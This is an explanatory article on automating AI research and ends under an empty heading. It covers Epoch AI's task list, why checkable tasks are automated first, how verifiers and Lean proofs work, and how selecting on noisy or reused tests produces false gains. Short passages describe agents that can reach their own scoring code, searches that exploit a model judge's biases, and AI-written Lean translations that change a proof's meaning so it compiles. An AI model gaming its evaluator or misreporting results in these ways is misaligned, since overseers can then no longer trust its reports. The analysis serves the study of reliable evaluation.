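# Automating AI research: which development tasks can be automated and how improvements are verified

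## The tasks that make up AI development

Automating AI research means using AI systems to do the work that produces new AI systems. That work includes writing code, preparing data, training models, testing them and deciding what to try next. Programs have long done small parts of it, mainly by searching through settings that a person would otherwise have tried by hand. Language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, now take on much larger parts, up to whole experiments.

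A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens, then train the model further, for instance on worked examples or on tasks with an automatic reward. They can do almost every part of this in more than one way, and much of AI research consists of finding out which way works better.

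### One improvement, from idea to adoption

This small example uses invented numbers but follows the usual steps. A researcher suspects that a language model would learn faster with a different activation function, the simple formula that each unit of the network applies to its input before passing the result on. Coming up with the idea takes her an afternoon. She then has to write it into the training code, make it run efficiently on the chips, and train a small model with it, perhaps a thousandth the size of the one her company sells.

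To judge the result she needs a metric, the number by which she will call it good or bad. The usual early metric for a language model is its loss on text that was not in the training data. For each token in that text, take the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that really came next, and average the negative logarithms:

loss = −(1/*N*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ), where *N* is the number of tokens

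A lower loss is better. A loss of 3.20 corresponds to a typical probability of about 4.1% for the right token, and a loss of 3.18 to about 4.2%. Later she will care about other metrics, such as the share of programming tasks that the model solves. To measure those, she needs an evaluation harness, which is the code that runs a model on a set of tasks and computes its score. Like any software, the harness can have bugs. For example, if it cuts off long answers, it will lower a wordy model's score even when the answers were right.

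A score means little without a baseline, the existing method against which she compares the new one. Her baseline is the same small model with the old activation function, trained on the same data with the same amount of computing. Suppose the new version reaches a loss of 3.18 and the baseline 3.20. She can't yet call this a gain, because training starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, so the difference could be due to chance. A number called the seed fixes those random choices, and changing it changes the final loss even when the method stays the same. She therefore trains each version five times, with five different seeds.

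| Version | Loss in five runs with different seeds | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Old activation function | 3.18, 3.19, 3.20, 3.21, 3.22 | 3.20 |
| New activation function | 3.16, 3.17, 3.18, 3.19, 3.20 | 3.18 |

The runs within each version have a standard deviation of about 0.016. If she had trained each version only once, the uncertainty on the difference would have been about 0.022, more than the gain she is looking for. Even if the new function really is better by 0.02, the old one would come out ahead nearly one time in five when comparing a single pair of runs. Five runs of each version reduce the uncertainty to 0.010. The gain is now twice the uncertainty, which is only decent evidence, and getting it took five times as many training runs.

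She has probably also adjusted other settings, such as the learning rate (the size of each update to the weights), and kept whatever gave the lowest loss on the same sample of text. The model has never trained on that text, but her choices have come to depend on it. For the final comparison, she therefore uses a held-out test, meaning data or tasks that she uses only to check the finished result.

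A gain on a small model may shrink or vanish on a large one. Researchers speak of transfer when a gain found on one model, dataset or scale also appears on another. By a common rule of thumb, the computing that a training run needs is proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens, so a model with a thousand times the weights, trained on a thousand times the text, needs about a million times as much computing. Nobody tests every idea at that scale. Instead, a researcher repeats the comparison on progressively larger models and drops the idea if the gain disappears. If the gain persists, someone has to decide whether to include the idea in the company's next big training run, along with dozens of other changes that nobody has tested in exactly that combination.

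OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar path with more engineering. Researchers design improvements, write evaluations, build the infrastructure to test ideas at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and integrate the winning ideas into a core training run. A failure at any point can hold up everything else. As of September 2026, people at OpenAI still chose which results to pursue and what to scale up. In 2024, Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, interviewed eight researchers, who described their work as a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result. The resulting study, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, reports that forming hypotheses was quick and implementation was time-consuming, though both were crucial.

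### A program in the researcher's place

In outline, the example is a loop: propose a change, run it, score it, keep it if the score improves, and repeat from the best version so far. The loop can run without a person if programs can do every step.

Architecture search is the older way of automating the research loop. An architecture is the design of a neural network, including how many layers it has, how they connect and which activation function they use. In the classic version, a person defines a set of possible designs, and a program picks one, trains it and compares its score with earlier ones to choose the next. The program may try thousands of designs, but it can't add to the set, so it will never find a new activation function that the researcher didn't include.

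A research agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can write code, run experiments and act on the results. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes agents in general as systems that work independently for minutes or hours, calling tools and iterating towards a solution. In the example above, a research agent would open the training code, put in the new activation function, start the five runs, read the logs and decide what to change next. It can try anything it can express in code instead of choosing from a menu, so it is far more flexible than a classic architecture search. But unless someone restricts its access, the code it can access may include the code that computes its score.

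A language model alone only produces text, so an agent also needs an agent scaffold, the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. When the model writes a command, the scaffold executes it and returns the output. When the history grows too long for the model to take in, the scaffold may condense it into notes. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, classes scaffolding with tool use and prompt engineering as methods that change how a model is used, unlike fine-tuning, which changes its weights. A developer or another agent can thus improve an agent in an afternoon by rewriting its scaffold, without a training run.

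Engineers often call both the agent scaffold and the evaluation harness a "harness", which can cause confusion. The scaffold helps the model do a task, while the evaluation harness determines the model's score. Improving the scaffold is therefore very different from changing the evaluation harness.

### Why forecasters want a list of tasks

If AI systems can improve AI systems, each improvement may make the next one come sooner. Much of the interest in automating AI research comes from this possible feedback loop. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term recursive self-improvement for the end point of the trend, an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. The company, which makes Claude, adds that this has not happened yet and is not inevitable. Forecasters call a dramatic acceleration of this kind an intelligence explosion. Forecasts about AI depend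 heavily on whether one is near, since progress that would otherwise take years might then take months.

How much AI could speed up research depends on the work it can't yet do. Suppose that writing code takes up half the time of a research project. If AI cuts that time to nothing, the project goes twice as fast, and no further improvement in coding will help. If coding takes up 90% of the time, the limit is ten times as fast, and at 99% it is a hundred times. This is Amdahl's law, originally a rule about computer processors. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI research: the process can go only as fast as its slowest stage, so each further step towards full automation brings a greater speed-up than the one before. OpenAI says its own researchers will shift their effort towards the tasks that are hardest to automate, and names computing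 power as another limit. Forecasters therefore need to know in detail what the remaining work consists of.

The usual forecasting methods don't supply this. They mostly extrapolate from past data on whatever was easy to measure. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, identifies two such measures. One is the computing power that goes into AI, but forecasters then have to guess how much of it would match a top researcher. The other is the "time horizon" used by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR's tasks are much tidier than research. A trend in AI's performance on tasks like fine-tuning a small, old language model may not carry over to coordinating five projects across a million lines of code with no clear criterion of success.

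Economists who study automation use O\*NET, a database that breaks down about 1,000 US occupations into tasks and skills. Its categories are too broad for AI research. The nearest occupation is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and its first task is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything the researcher in the example did. So Denain, Kwon and Ho wrote a more detailed list for AI development alone.

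### Epoch AI's list and its scale

The list, published in June 2026, has more than sixty tasks in six groups, drawn from earlier literature and the authors' own brainstorming. The groups follow the order of the work:

- Decide: what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. The researcher's choice to spend a month on activation functions belongs here, as does the final choice to scale up.
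- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications.
- Build: code and datasets.
- Run: training and evaluation runs, the hardware under them, and the systems that serve finished models to users.
- Analyse: the results of experiments, the behaviour of models, and work from outside the company.
- Communicate: findings, feedback, status and decisions.

Each group splits further. "Run", for instance, has three parts. The first is monitoring training and evaluation runs and fixing problems as they emerge, the second is keeping large clusters of chips working and well used, and the third is keeping the service to users stable. Each part is then divided into individual tasks. Denain, Kwon and Ho split a task whenever AI might plausibly take over its parts at very different times. They made especially fine divisions where a task requires "taste", such as judging whether a training recipe deserves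 a larger run, because people disagree about how soon AI will manage it. They decided against sorting the tasks by stage of model development because "write code for experiments" would then have appeared under every stage.

Every task also carries a rating for how far the AI systems of the time automated it.

| Rating | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Adds nothing | Everything |
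| 1, marginal | Helps now and then with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text | The same work in the same way as before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drive, and review everything |
| 3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces together |
| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct and approve |
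| 5, autonomous | Does the task from end to end | Little or nothing |

For the activation function, at level 2 the researcher would write the code and a model would fill in or fix parts of it. At level 4, she would ask for a test of the function against the baseline and get back code, runs and a comparison, which she would then have to check. Most of the argument about automation concerns levels 3 to 5, where the human goes from making decisions to approving them and then to doing almost nothing.

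The ratings are the authors' own judgement. They call the method "quite subjective" and hope that others will replace it with something better, such as benchmarks inside the companies. They published the list in a newsletter whose posts, according to Epoch AI, represent only their authors' views. Each rating is best read as an informed opinion about one task at one date. Measured success can differ greatly even between similar kinds of engineering. OpenAI sorted its own agents' work by the same list and put their success at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

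The list is also limited because it describes how people do AI research, and AI systems might do it differently. Denain, Kwon and Ho give the example of writing a memo with the key takeaways of an experiment, which agents may not need to do if they have other ways of passing results to one another. A low rating on that task would then not indicate how close full automation is. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, point out that the list covers research decisions, such as which experiment to run next and whether to commit a large amount of computing, but leaves out safety decisions, such as whether to relax the monitoring of AI agents.

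Adding up the ratings can also hide whether AI leads every task in a project. Anthropic has used the same scale on its own research and development. Pistillo and colleagues report that in August 2026 Claude led 26% of the work, reached at least "collaborates" on more than 90%, and was fully autonomous on no part that the company measured. The 26% could mean that Claude leads about a quarter of the tasks in every project, with people making the decisions in between. It could also mean that Claude leads every task in a quarter of the projects, from the idea to the comparison with the baseline, in which case the whole loop already runs there with people only supervising. Because the total is the same in both cases, Pistillo and colleagues ask companies to publish a rating for each category of task and to flag any line of research in which AI leads every category.

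## Why tasks with checkable results are automated first

Separate automation ratings for each category of task would probably be high for writing code and low for deciding what to work on. The usual explanation is that AI takes over a task sooner when a program can check the result. An agent can then find a good answer by making many attempts, and a company can use the same check to train better models.

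### What makes a task easy to automate

A kernel is code that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a particular kind of chip. Faster kernels make every training run cheaper. An agent can rewrite a kernel in minutes, and a short program can then time the new version and compare its output with the old one's. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, describes kernel design as unusually well suited to AI because its rewards are easy to verify.

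Kernel design has four properties that make a task suitable for automation:

- An attempt is cheap. It takes some text from a language model and a few seconds on a chip.
- The score comes quickly, so each attempt can build on the last.
- The score is precise. Timings vary a little, but repeating them costs almost nothing.
- A good score is close to what people want. A kernel that gives the same output in half the time is nearly always the better kernel.

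The activation function in the earlier example is worse in all these respects. Each attempt needs a training run, the loss is known only when the run ends, the gain is about as large as the noise, and a low loss on a small model is not the final goal.

On a task with these properties, an agent can succeed without being reliable. Suppose one attempt in a hundred works and the check always detects it. The chance of at least one success is then 63% in a hundred independent attempts and 95% in three hundred. METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report* shows this pattern in models from 2024. Most of the agents' solutions to its engineering problems scored close to zero, where zero means no improvement on the solution METR supplied. But the agents submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as human experts, and on a kernel problem two of the models found solutions that beat all nine experts. METR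 adds that its problems had clearer goals and quicker feedback than real research engineering.

The same properties help with training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a verifier (whatever decides whether a result counts as a success) scores them, and the training procedure makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. Any task with an automatic verifier can therefore supply large amounts of training data. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* defines verifier's law as the rule that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Ideally, everyone agrees on what a good solution is, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, and the scores have little noise and rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

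"Low noise" in that list covers both how precise a score is and how closely it matches what people want. More runs will average out random variation, as the five seeds did for the activation function, but they won't help if the score measures the wrong thing.

As evidence for the law, the essay cites AI's success in solving most proposed benchmarks. It also notes that hard-to-check benchmarks rarely become popular, so the record contains few hard-to-check tasks and can't show how far AI lags on them. The argument from training is better support, though it leaves some room for exceptions. Developers can make a task more checkable by preparing an answer key or a thorough set of tests. They can also train a model without a verifier, by having it imitate people. The post *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* lists several parts of research that companies can train models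 to do in either way, including turning instructions into code, running experiments, looking for bugs and noticing anomalies in data. Where rewards are hard to construct, a company can record what its own researchers type for a model to imitate.

*9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* argues that "hard to verify" also covers several different problems. A full-size training run is very expensive to judge, but people can read off the loss at the end. Whether a research question was worth asking may have no agreed answer, however much is spent on finding one. One commenter on the post expects AI to take over much sooner on tasks that are merely expensive to verify than on the rest.

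### What each kind of check guarantees

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) ranks verifiers by soundness, meaning whether a claim that passes the check must be true, and by resistance to gaming, meaning how hard it is to pass the check without deserving to. The table applies these criteria to the checks that matter most in AI development, from strongest to weakest.

| Verifier | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
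|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The stated theorem follows from the axioms | Whether it was the right statement |
| Test suite | The program gives the expected results on the test inputs | How it behaves on all other inputs |
| Measured loss or speed | This version reached this number in this run | Whether chance explains it, and whether it transfers |
| Benchmark score | The model solved this share of these tasks | Whether the tasks represent the ability in question |
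| Expert opinion | A knowledgeable person finds the result convincing | Whether another expert would agree |
| Model as judge | Another model rates the result highly | Whether that model is right, and whether the result exploits its biases |

The bottom two rows are the hardest to rank because experts are inconsistent too. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, had two different committees review the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Ding and colleagues still place experts above model judges, which agree only roughly with people and give higher scores to longer answers and to their own output. An agent that tries thousands of variants on the same judge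 will tend to discover these biases, even if nobody intended it to.

However, model judges are much cheaper, and a model can grade thousands of outputs in the time an expert needs to grade one paper. A developer who wants rewards for a task with no better check therefore has a strong incentive to use a model judge, even though it is the weakest verifier in the table.

A single project may also rely on several verifiers. Suppose an agent reports that a new activation function lowers the loss by 0.02 because it keeps the training signal from fading in the deeper layers. Measurements support the figure, but the explanation may rest only on a model's judgement. Ding and colleagues warn that a well-checked claim often makes an unchecked one beside it seem more credible.

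### What a formal proof leaves open

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write proofs so that a computer checks every step. Readers don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, or even be able to follow it. The check is also fast. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long, and Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker accepted all of it in under 28 minutes.

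The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the result on four grounds. The code compiled, several checkers accepted the proof, and two tools confirmed that it proved exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The fourth ground was that Mathlib's statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. For that, the communities relied on experts in Lean and number theory who had read it carefully, because a program can compare two formal statements but a person first has to decide that one of them is right.

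It is easy to misstate a theorem in Lean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example with Fermat's last theorem, according to which *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean lets *a*, *b* and *c* be any natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. The statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but it still compiles. This mistake would be noticed when nobody could prove the theorem. A mistake that made the theorem too easy would be worse, since Lean would accept a proof of it.

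In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Xena counts 290 theorems among them that come with Lean code. For about 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said it did. One paper claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper. Some statements are also very long. A reader would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions to know what the program had proved in an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra.

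A valid Lean proof also doesn't show that the written proof accompanying it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI translating an argument into Lean can change its meaning to get something that compiles. They report such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. This matters more to someone who wants to build on the written argument than to someone who only wants to know whether the formal theorem is true.

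Proof checkers are themselves software, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bugs found in them in 2026, as AI models became good at finding bugs. In response, Breitner wrote a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness, and the Lean community used it on the Riemann proof. He had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

Proofs about software are closer to AI development than proofs in mathematics are. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover particular entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a simplified model of one kind of chip and operating system. They show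 that, within those limits, the programs exit normally without a crash or memory error. A program could meet that standard and still give a wrong answer. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, specifying what the software should do becomes the bottleneck. They write for a company that sells verification, but the examples from mathematics also support their argument.

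Formal proof can check only some results in AI research. It could establish that a faster kernel computes the same function as the old one. But a researcher has to measure whether a new activation function lowers the loss on internet text, because no known theorem will establish that it does.

### Architecture search and evaluation harnesses

Architecture search seems to fit the criteria well when the models are small, because candidates are easy to generate, a program can compute a single score for each, and each attempt takes little compute. But the developer wants an architecture that works in a large model, where each attempt takes more compute.

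König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) call the small models proxies in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*. One team accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion weights from proxies that used a thousandth of the computing. Predictions are less dependable when the training recipe changes, which is a problem for architecture search, where every candidate changes the recipe. Proxies also can't reveal an ability that appears only above a certain size. König and colleagues point out that a researcher can't learn from small models alone, however many she trains, whether their results will hold for large ones.

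A search that tests candidates on small models only needs to put them in the right order, not predict the exact loss of a large model. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) tested this for choices of training data, with more than 20,000 training runs. At standard learning rates, the rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. At much lower learning rates, it rose above 0.92. How well the small models ranked the data therefore depended on a setting unrelated to the data. *Predictable Scaling* (2026) found something similar in recommender systems, where the best way to make a low-compute proxy was different for each of four architectures. A search that shrinks every candidate in the same way may thus give some architectures an advantage that disappears at full size.

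Building an evaluation harness is about as checkable as other programming. A harness is ordinary code, so an agent can write it, run it and fix whatever breaks. The agent can also test the harness on answers whose scores are known. If the agent feeds in ten right answers and ten wrong ones, the score should be 50%. If one of the right answers is very long and the score comes out at 45%, the harness may be cutting off long answers.

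No such test shows that the harness measures the right thing. König and colleagues use the term construct validity for whether the number reflects what the researcher set out to study. They give the example of evaluators who save money by running a model on a small part of a benchmark and estimating its full score. Such estimates fail for the best models, which developers most want to compare, yet a harness that used this shortcut could pass every software test. The tasks can also be misleading. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* mentions METR's finding that many code changes that pass the tests of SWE-bench, a popular programming benchmark, would not be good enough to merge into the real project.

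An error in architecture search is easier to catch than a flaw in an evaluation harness, because an architecture that only looked good on small models will perform worse than expected when someone trains a large one. A bad harness may go unnoticed for much longer, since developers will also use its scores to judge the large model.

### How much partial automation speeds up the whole

Suppose AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone. Amdahl's law then gives the effect on the whole project:

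speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

The denominator is the time the project now takes, as a fraction of the original time. If 60% of the work becomes 10 times faster, the denominator is 0.40 + 0.06 = 0.46, so the whole project becomes about 2.2 times faster.

This assumes that the remaining work stays the same, but AI often creates more to check. For example, a project might have needed 100 hours before AI, with 60 for writing code, 20 for checking and 20 for everything else.

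| | Code | Checking | Everything else | Total hours | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 | 1 |
| Code 10 times faster | 6 | 20 | 20 | 46 | 2.2 |
| Code 10 times faster, checking doubles | 6 | 40 | 20 | 66 | 1.5 |
| Code instant, checking doubles | 0 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 1.7 |
| Code 10 times faster, checking halves | 6 | 10 | 20 | 36 | 2.8 |

If checking time doubles, the gain falls from about 2.2 times to about 1.5 times. Making the coding instant would recover little of the loss, because only six hours of coding are left to save. If checking grew to 74 hours, there would be no gain. An automatic verifier therefore both lets an agent do the task quickly and spares people the extra checking afterwards.

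*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a paper covered by MIT Sloan, presents an economic model of the gap between fast AI output and slower human verification. Reviewers try to keep up by checking code line by line, but this becomes less workable as the code grows, and the code often goes into use anyway. The project then keeps its nominal 2.2 times speedup but contains more unchecked code.

### Whether incremental work is enough

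The main objection to expecting much from checkable tasks is that they leave out the most important parts of research. Kirgis and colleagues argue that agents can't "hill-climb" (improve a score step by step) their way to choosing hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle a question, or learning that an approach has failed and they should start over. In the activation function example, no metric led the researcher to study activation functions instead of the training data, and the loss doesn't show how many model sizes she should try before she believes the gain. When Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers, the agents managed the engineering but made little progress on the questions.

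In principle, a company could train a model to have better ideas by rewarding ideas that led to good results. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* explains that this is difficult because such results are sparse and come long after the idea.

Some tasks may look uncheckable only because AI is still bad at them. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested whether 12 models, released over three years, could reproduce an experiment from a well-known AI safety paper, and scored each attempt on 14 requirements. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed to reproduce the experiment correctly, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. The earliest attempts were so poor that there was almost nothing to check. Years of failure therefore don't necessarily mean a lack of progress. The result is weaker evidence about open research questions, because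 the requirements came from a finished paper, and nobody can write such a list for an experiment that no one has thought of yet.

Clark answers the objection differently. He agrees that AI can't yet invent radical new ideas, but thinks it may not need to. He says the field mostly advances when people take a system that works, scale it up, see what breaks, fix it and scale it up again. Breakthroughs like the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, are rare. Much of the remaining work is running variations on earlier experiments, which architecture search was already automating years ago. In May 2026 Clark estimated at least a 60% chance of AI research and development with no human involvement by the end of 2028.

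Most AI research is probably incremental, but it doesn't follow that incremental work produces most of the progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) removed past improvements from small language models to measure what each had contributed. A handful accounted for most of the gains, while many others added little. A system that produced only typical improvements could therefore do most of what researchers do and still deliver much less than half of the progress, though an automated search might also find the next big improvement.

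The case for partial automation is stronger, since it doesn't depend on AI having good ideas. If agents write the code, run the experiments and watch for problems, researchers can test their own ideas sooner. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* makes this argument, though its title goes too far, because whatever AI can't do still limits the speedup. In Epoch AI's 2024 interviews, some researchers' descriptions of their work suggested that agents able to pass the engineering tests of the time might automate half of the researchers' hours, which would make the researchers at most twice as fast. Two of the eight participants were more sceptical because research depends on harder, more open-ended tasks. Another warned that counting hours could overstate or understate the speedup, because automation might affect some research tasks far more than others.

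## How choosing by a flawed score produces false improvements

An automated search tries many changes and keeps the one with the best score. The people running it then tend to quote that score as the size of the improvement. But the winning score is usually too high, even when every measurement was careful, because changes rank highly partly on merit and partly on errors in their favor. This produces false improvements, which are gains that either disappear outside the test that showed them or are credited to a method that didn't cause them.

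For any single change,

observed gain = true gain + random noise + gain from exploiting the metric

The true gain is the average improvement the change would produce across all seeds and all the tasks that matter to the developer. Noise is chance variation that can raise or lower the score. Exploitation reliably raises the score without the improvement the metric is meant to detect, as when a model judge gives higher marks to longer answers.

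The score depends on luck in the test questions as well as in the seed, since a model may happen to know the answers to more of these 500 questions than of another 500. The luck in the questions stays the same while the developer keeps using them, so a search can adapt to it.

### Why the best of many useless changes looks good

Suppose a research agent tries 100 changes to a training recipe and scores each one by the percentage of programming tasks that the trained model solves. None of the changes has any effect. The agent knows the baseline score almost exactly from many earlier runs, but it trains each changed version only once, and the noise in a single run's score has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points.

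A useless change has about a 5% chance of scoring half a point or more above the baseline. The chance that none of the 100 useless changes does so is 0.952¹⁰⁰, or less than 1%, so the agent is almost certain to find at least one "improvement" of half a point or more.

If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected score of the best of *K* useless changes is

expected best = σ × κ(*K*)

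Here κ(*K*) is the average size of the largest of *K* random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Useless changes tried | κ | Expected best score, with noise of 0.3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | +0.31 |
| 16 | 1.77 | +0.53 |
| 100 | 2.51 | +0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | +0.97 |

The expected best score grows slowly with the number of changes tried, but an agent can easily try a thousand. The best score is inflated even if the agent doesn't cheat. Rerunning one method with many seeds and reporting only the best run has the same effect.

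A badly measured baseline adds further error. If the agent had trained the baseline only once and its score had been 0.3 points too low, all 100 changes would have looked 0.3 points better than they were. Trying more changes would not have averaged this error out, because every comparison uses the same baseline score.

### How much of the gain is real

A real search includes some changes that help and some that hurt. Suppose the true gains vary around zero with a standard deviation of τ. The observed gains then have a variance of τ² + σ², of which only τ² reflects real differences. The best estimate of a change's true gain scales its observed gain down by that fraction:

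estimated true gain = observed gain × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If τ is 0.1 points and σ is 0.3, the fraction is 0.01 / 0.10, or one tenth. An observed gain of +0.75 then implies a true gain of about +0.075, and the rest is luck. The winning change still has a nearly four in five chance of being better than the baseline. The number of changes tried doesn't appear in the formula because a longer search raises the top observed gain without changing the fraction of it that is real.

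The formula assumes that the average change is neutral, which may be too optimistic. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds and scored every rewrite on 600 questions that the search never used. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the version they would replace, depending on the setting. If the average change in the earlier example lowered the score by 0.1 points instead of leaving it unchanged, the estimated true gain of the winner, which had an observed gain of +0.75, would be −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.85 = −0.015 points. The winner would then be slightly more likely to hurt than to help, and the agent should accept nothing with an observed gain below +0.9.

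If the agent retrains the winner with new seeds, the average of the new runs is right in expectation, because those runs had no part in making it the winner. In the example with neutral changes, that average would be about +0.075. The agent has to leave out the original run, because averaging it with three fresh runs would still give about +0.24. A handful of fresh runs is enough to show that +0.75 was much too high. To show that the remaining +0.075 is real, the agent would need 64 fresh runs before the gain was twice its uncertainty.

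Extra seeds can also help the agent choose better in the first place. The next table keeps τ at 0.1 and σ at 0.3.

| How the agent spends its runs | Total runs | Expected score of the winner | Expected true gain of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 changes, 1 seed each | 100 | +0.79 | +0.08 |
| 10 changes, 10 seeds each | 100 | +0.21 | +0.11 |
| 100 changes, 9 seeds each | 900 | +0.35 | +0.18 |

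An agent with 100 runs is better off testing ten changes ten times each than a hundred changes once each, even though testing a hundred would make its reported results look far more impressive.

Hu and Tang found this kind of overstatement in practice. When their loops used 16 questions to choose between instructions, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on unused ones. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. Using more questions made the reported scores more accurate but didn't always lead to better instructions. True gains grew with the number of questions on a question-classification task, but not on school mathematics problems.

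### What happens when a search reuses a test

A held-out test starts to lose its independence as soon as an agent uses its score to decide what to try next. Each further score used this way makes the agent's methods depend more on the test, even if the agent never sees the questions.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that produces false improvements in machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit answers to a hidden test and see their score on a public leaderboard. The attacker submits many lists of random yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote on each question. Each kept list is only slightly better than chance, but the vote adds up these small advantages. The combined list scores well above 50% on the leaderboard, though the attacker has learned nothing about the subject. The false gain grows with √(*k*/*n*),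 where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* the number of hidden answers, so four times as many submissions double it.

Ordinary data analysis can produce the same effect by accident. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 10,000 random attributes for each of 20,000 examples, gave the examples random labels and split them into a training half and a held-out half. Their simulated analyst used the held-out half only to double-check its choice of attributes, which sounds like good practice. It kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier reached over 63% accuracy on the held-out half but did no better than 50% on new data, the most any classifier could truly achieve with random labels.

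One way to limit the damage is to count how much information the test gives away. If the test's replies add up to *b* bits, they could have taken at most 2ᵇ different forms, so the search could have ended with at most 2ᵇ different methods. A test with enough questions will be accurate for all of them at once. For a score between 0 and 1 on *n* questions, the gap between the test score and the true score is, with 95% probability, at most

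√((*b* × ln 2 + ln 40) / 2*n*)

On a test of 5,000 questions, the limit is about 2 points for a single method fixed in advance. If an agent asks 50 times whether its latest attempt beats its best so far and gets only a yes or no, the limit is about 6 points. If it gets the exact score each time, the limit rises to about 21 points, because each reply can carry about 12 bits. These are worst cases, and most searches stay far below them.

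Blum and Hardt use this idea in their Ladder, a leaderboard that releases a new score only when a submission beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. In the worst case, the Ladder's error grows roughly with the cube root of log *k*, while the attack's effect on an ordinary leaderboard grows with the square root of *k*. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions therefore multiplies the limit on the Ladder's error by about 1.3 and the attack's effect by 10. Dwork and colleagues propose Thresholdout, which compares a method's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which the analyst already knows. If they differ, it returns the held-out score with some random noise added, and it can do this only a fixed number of times.

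Both filters assume that only one party queries the test data. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that when entrants use several accounts, the number of test examples needed to keep the Ladder accurate grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A company whose agents all use one test and share their results would have a similar problem.

### How much reuse matters in practice

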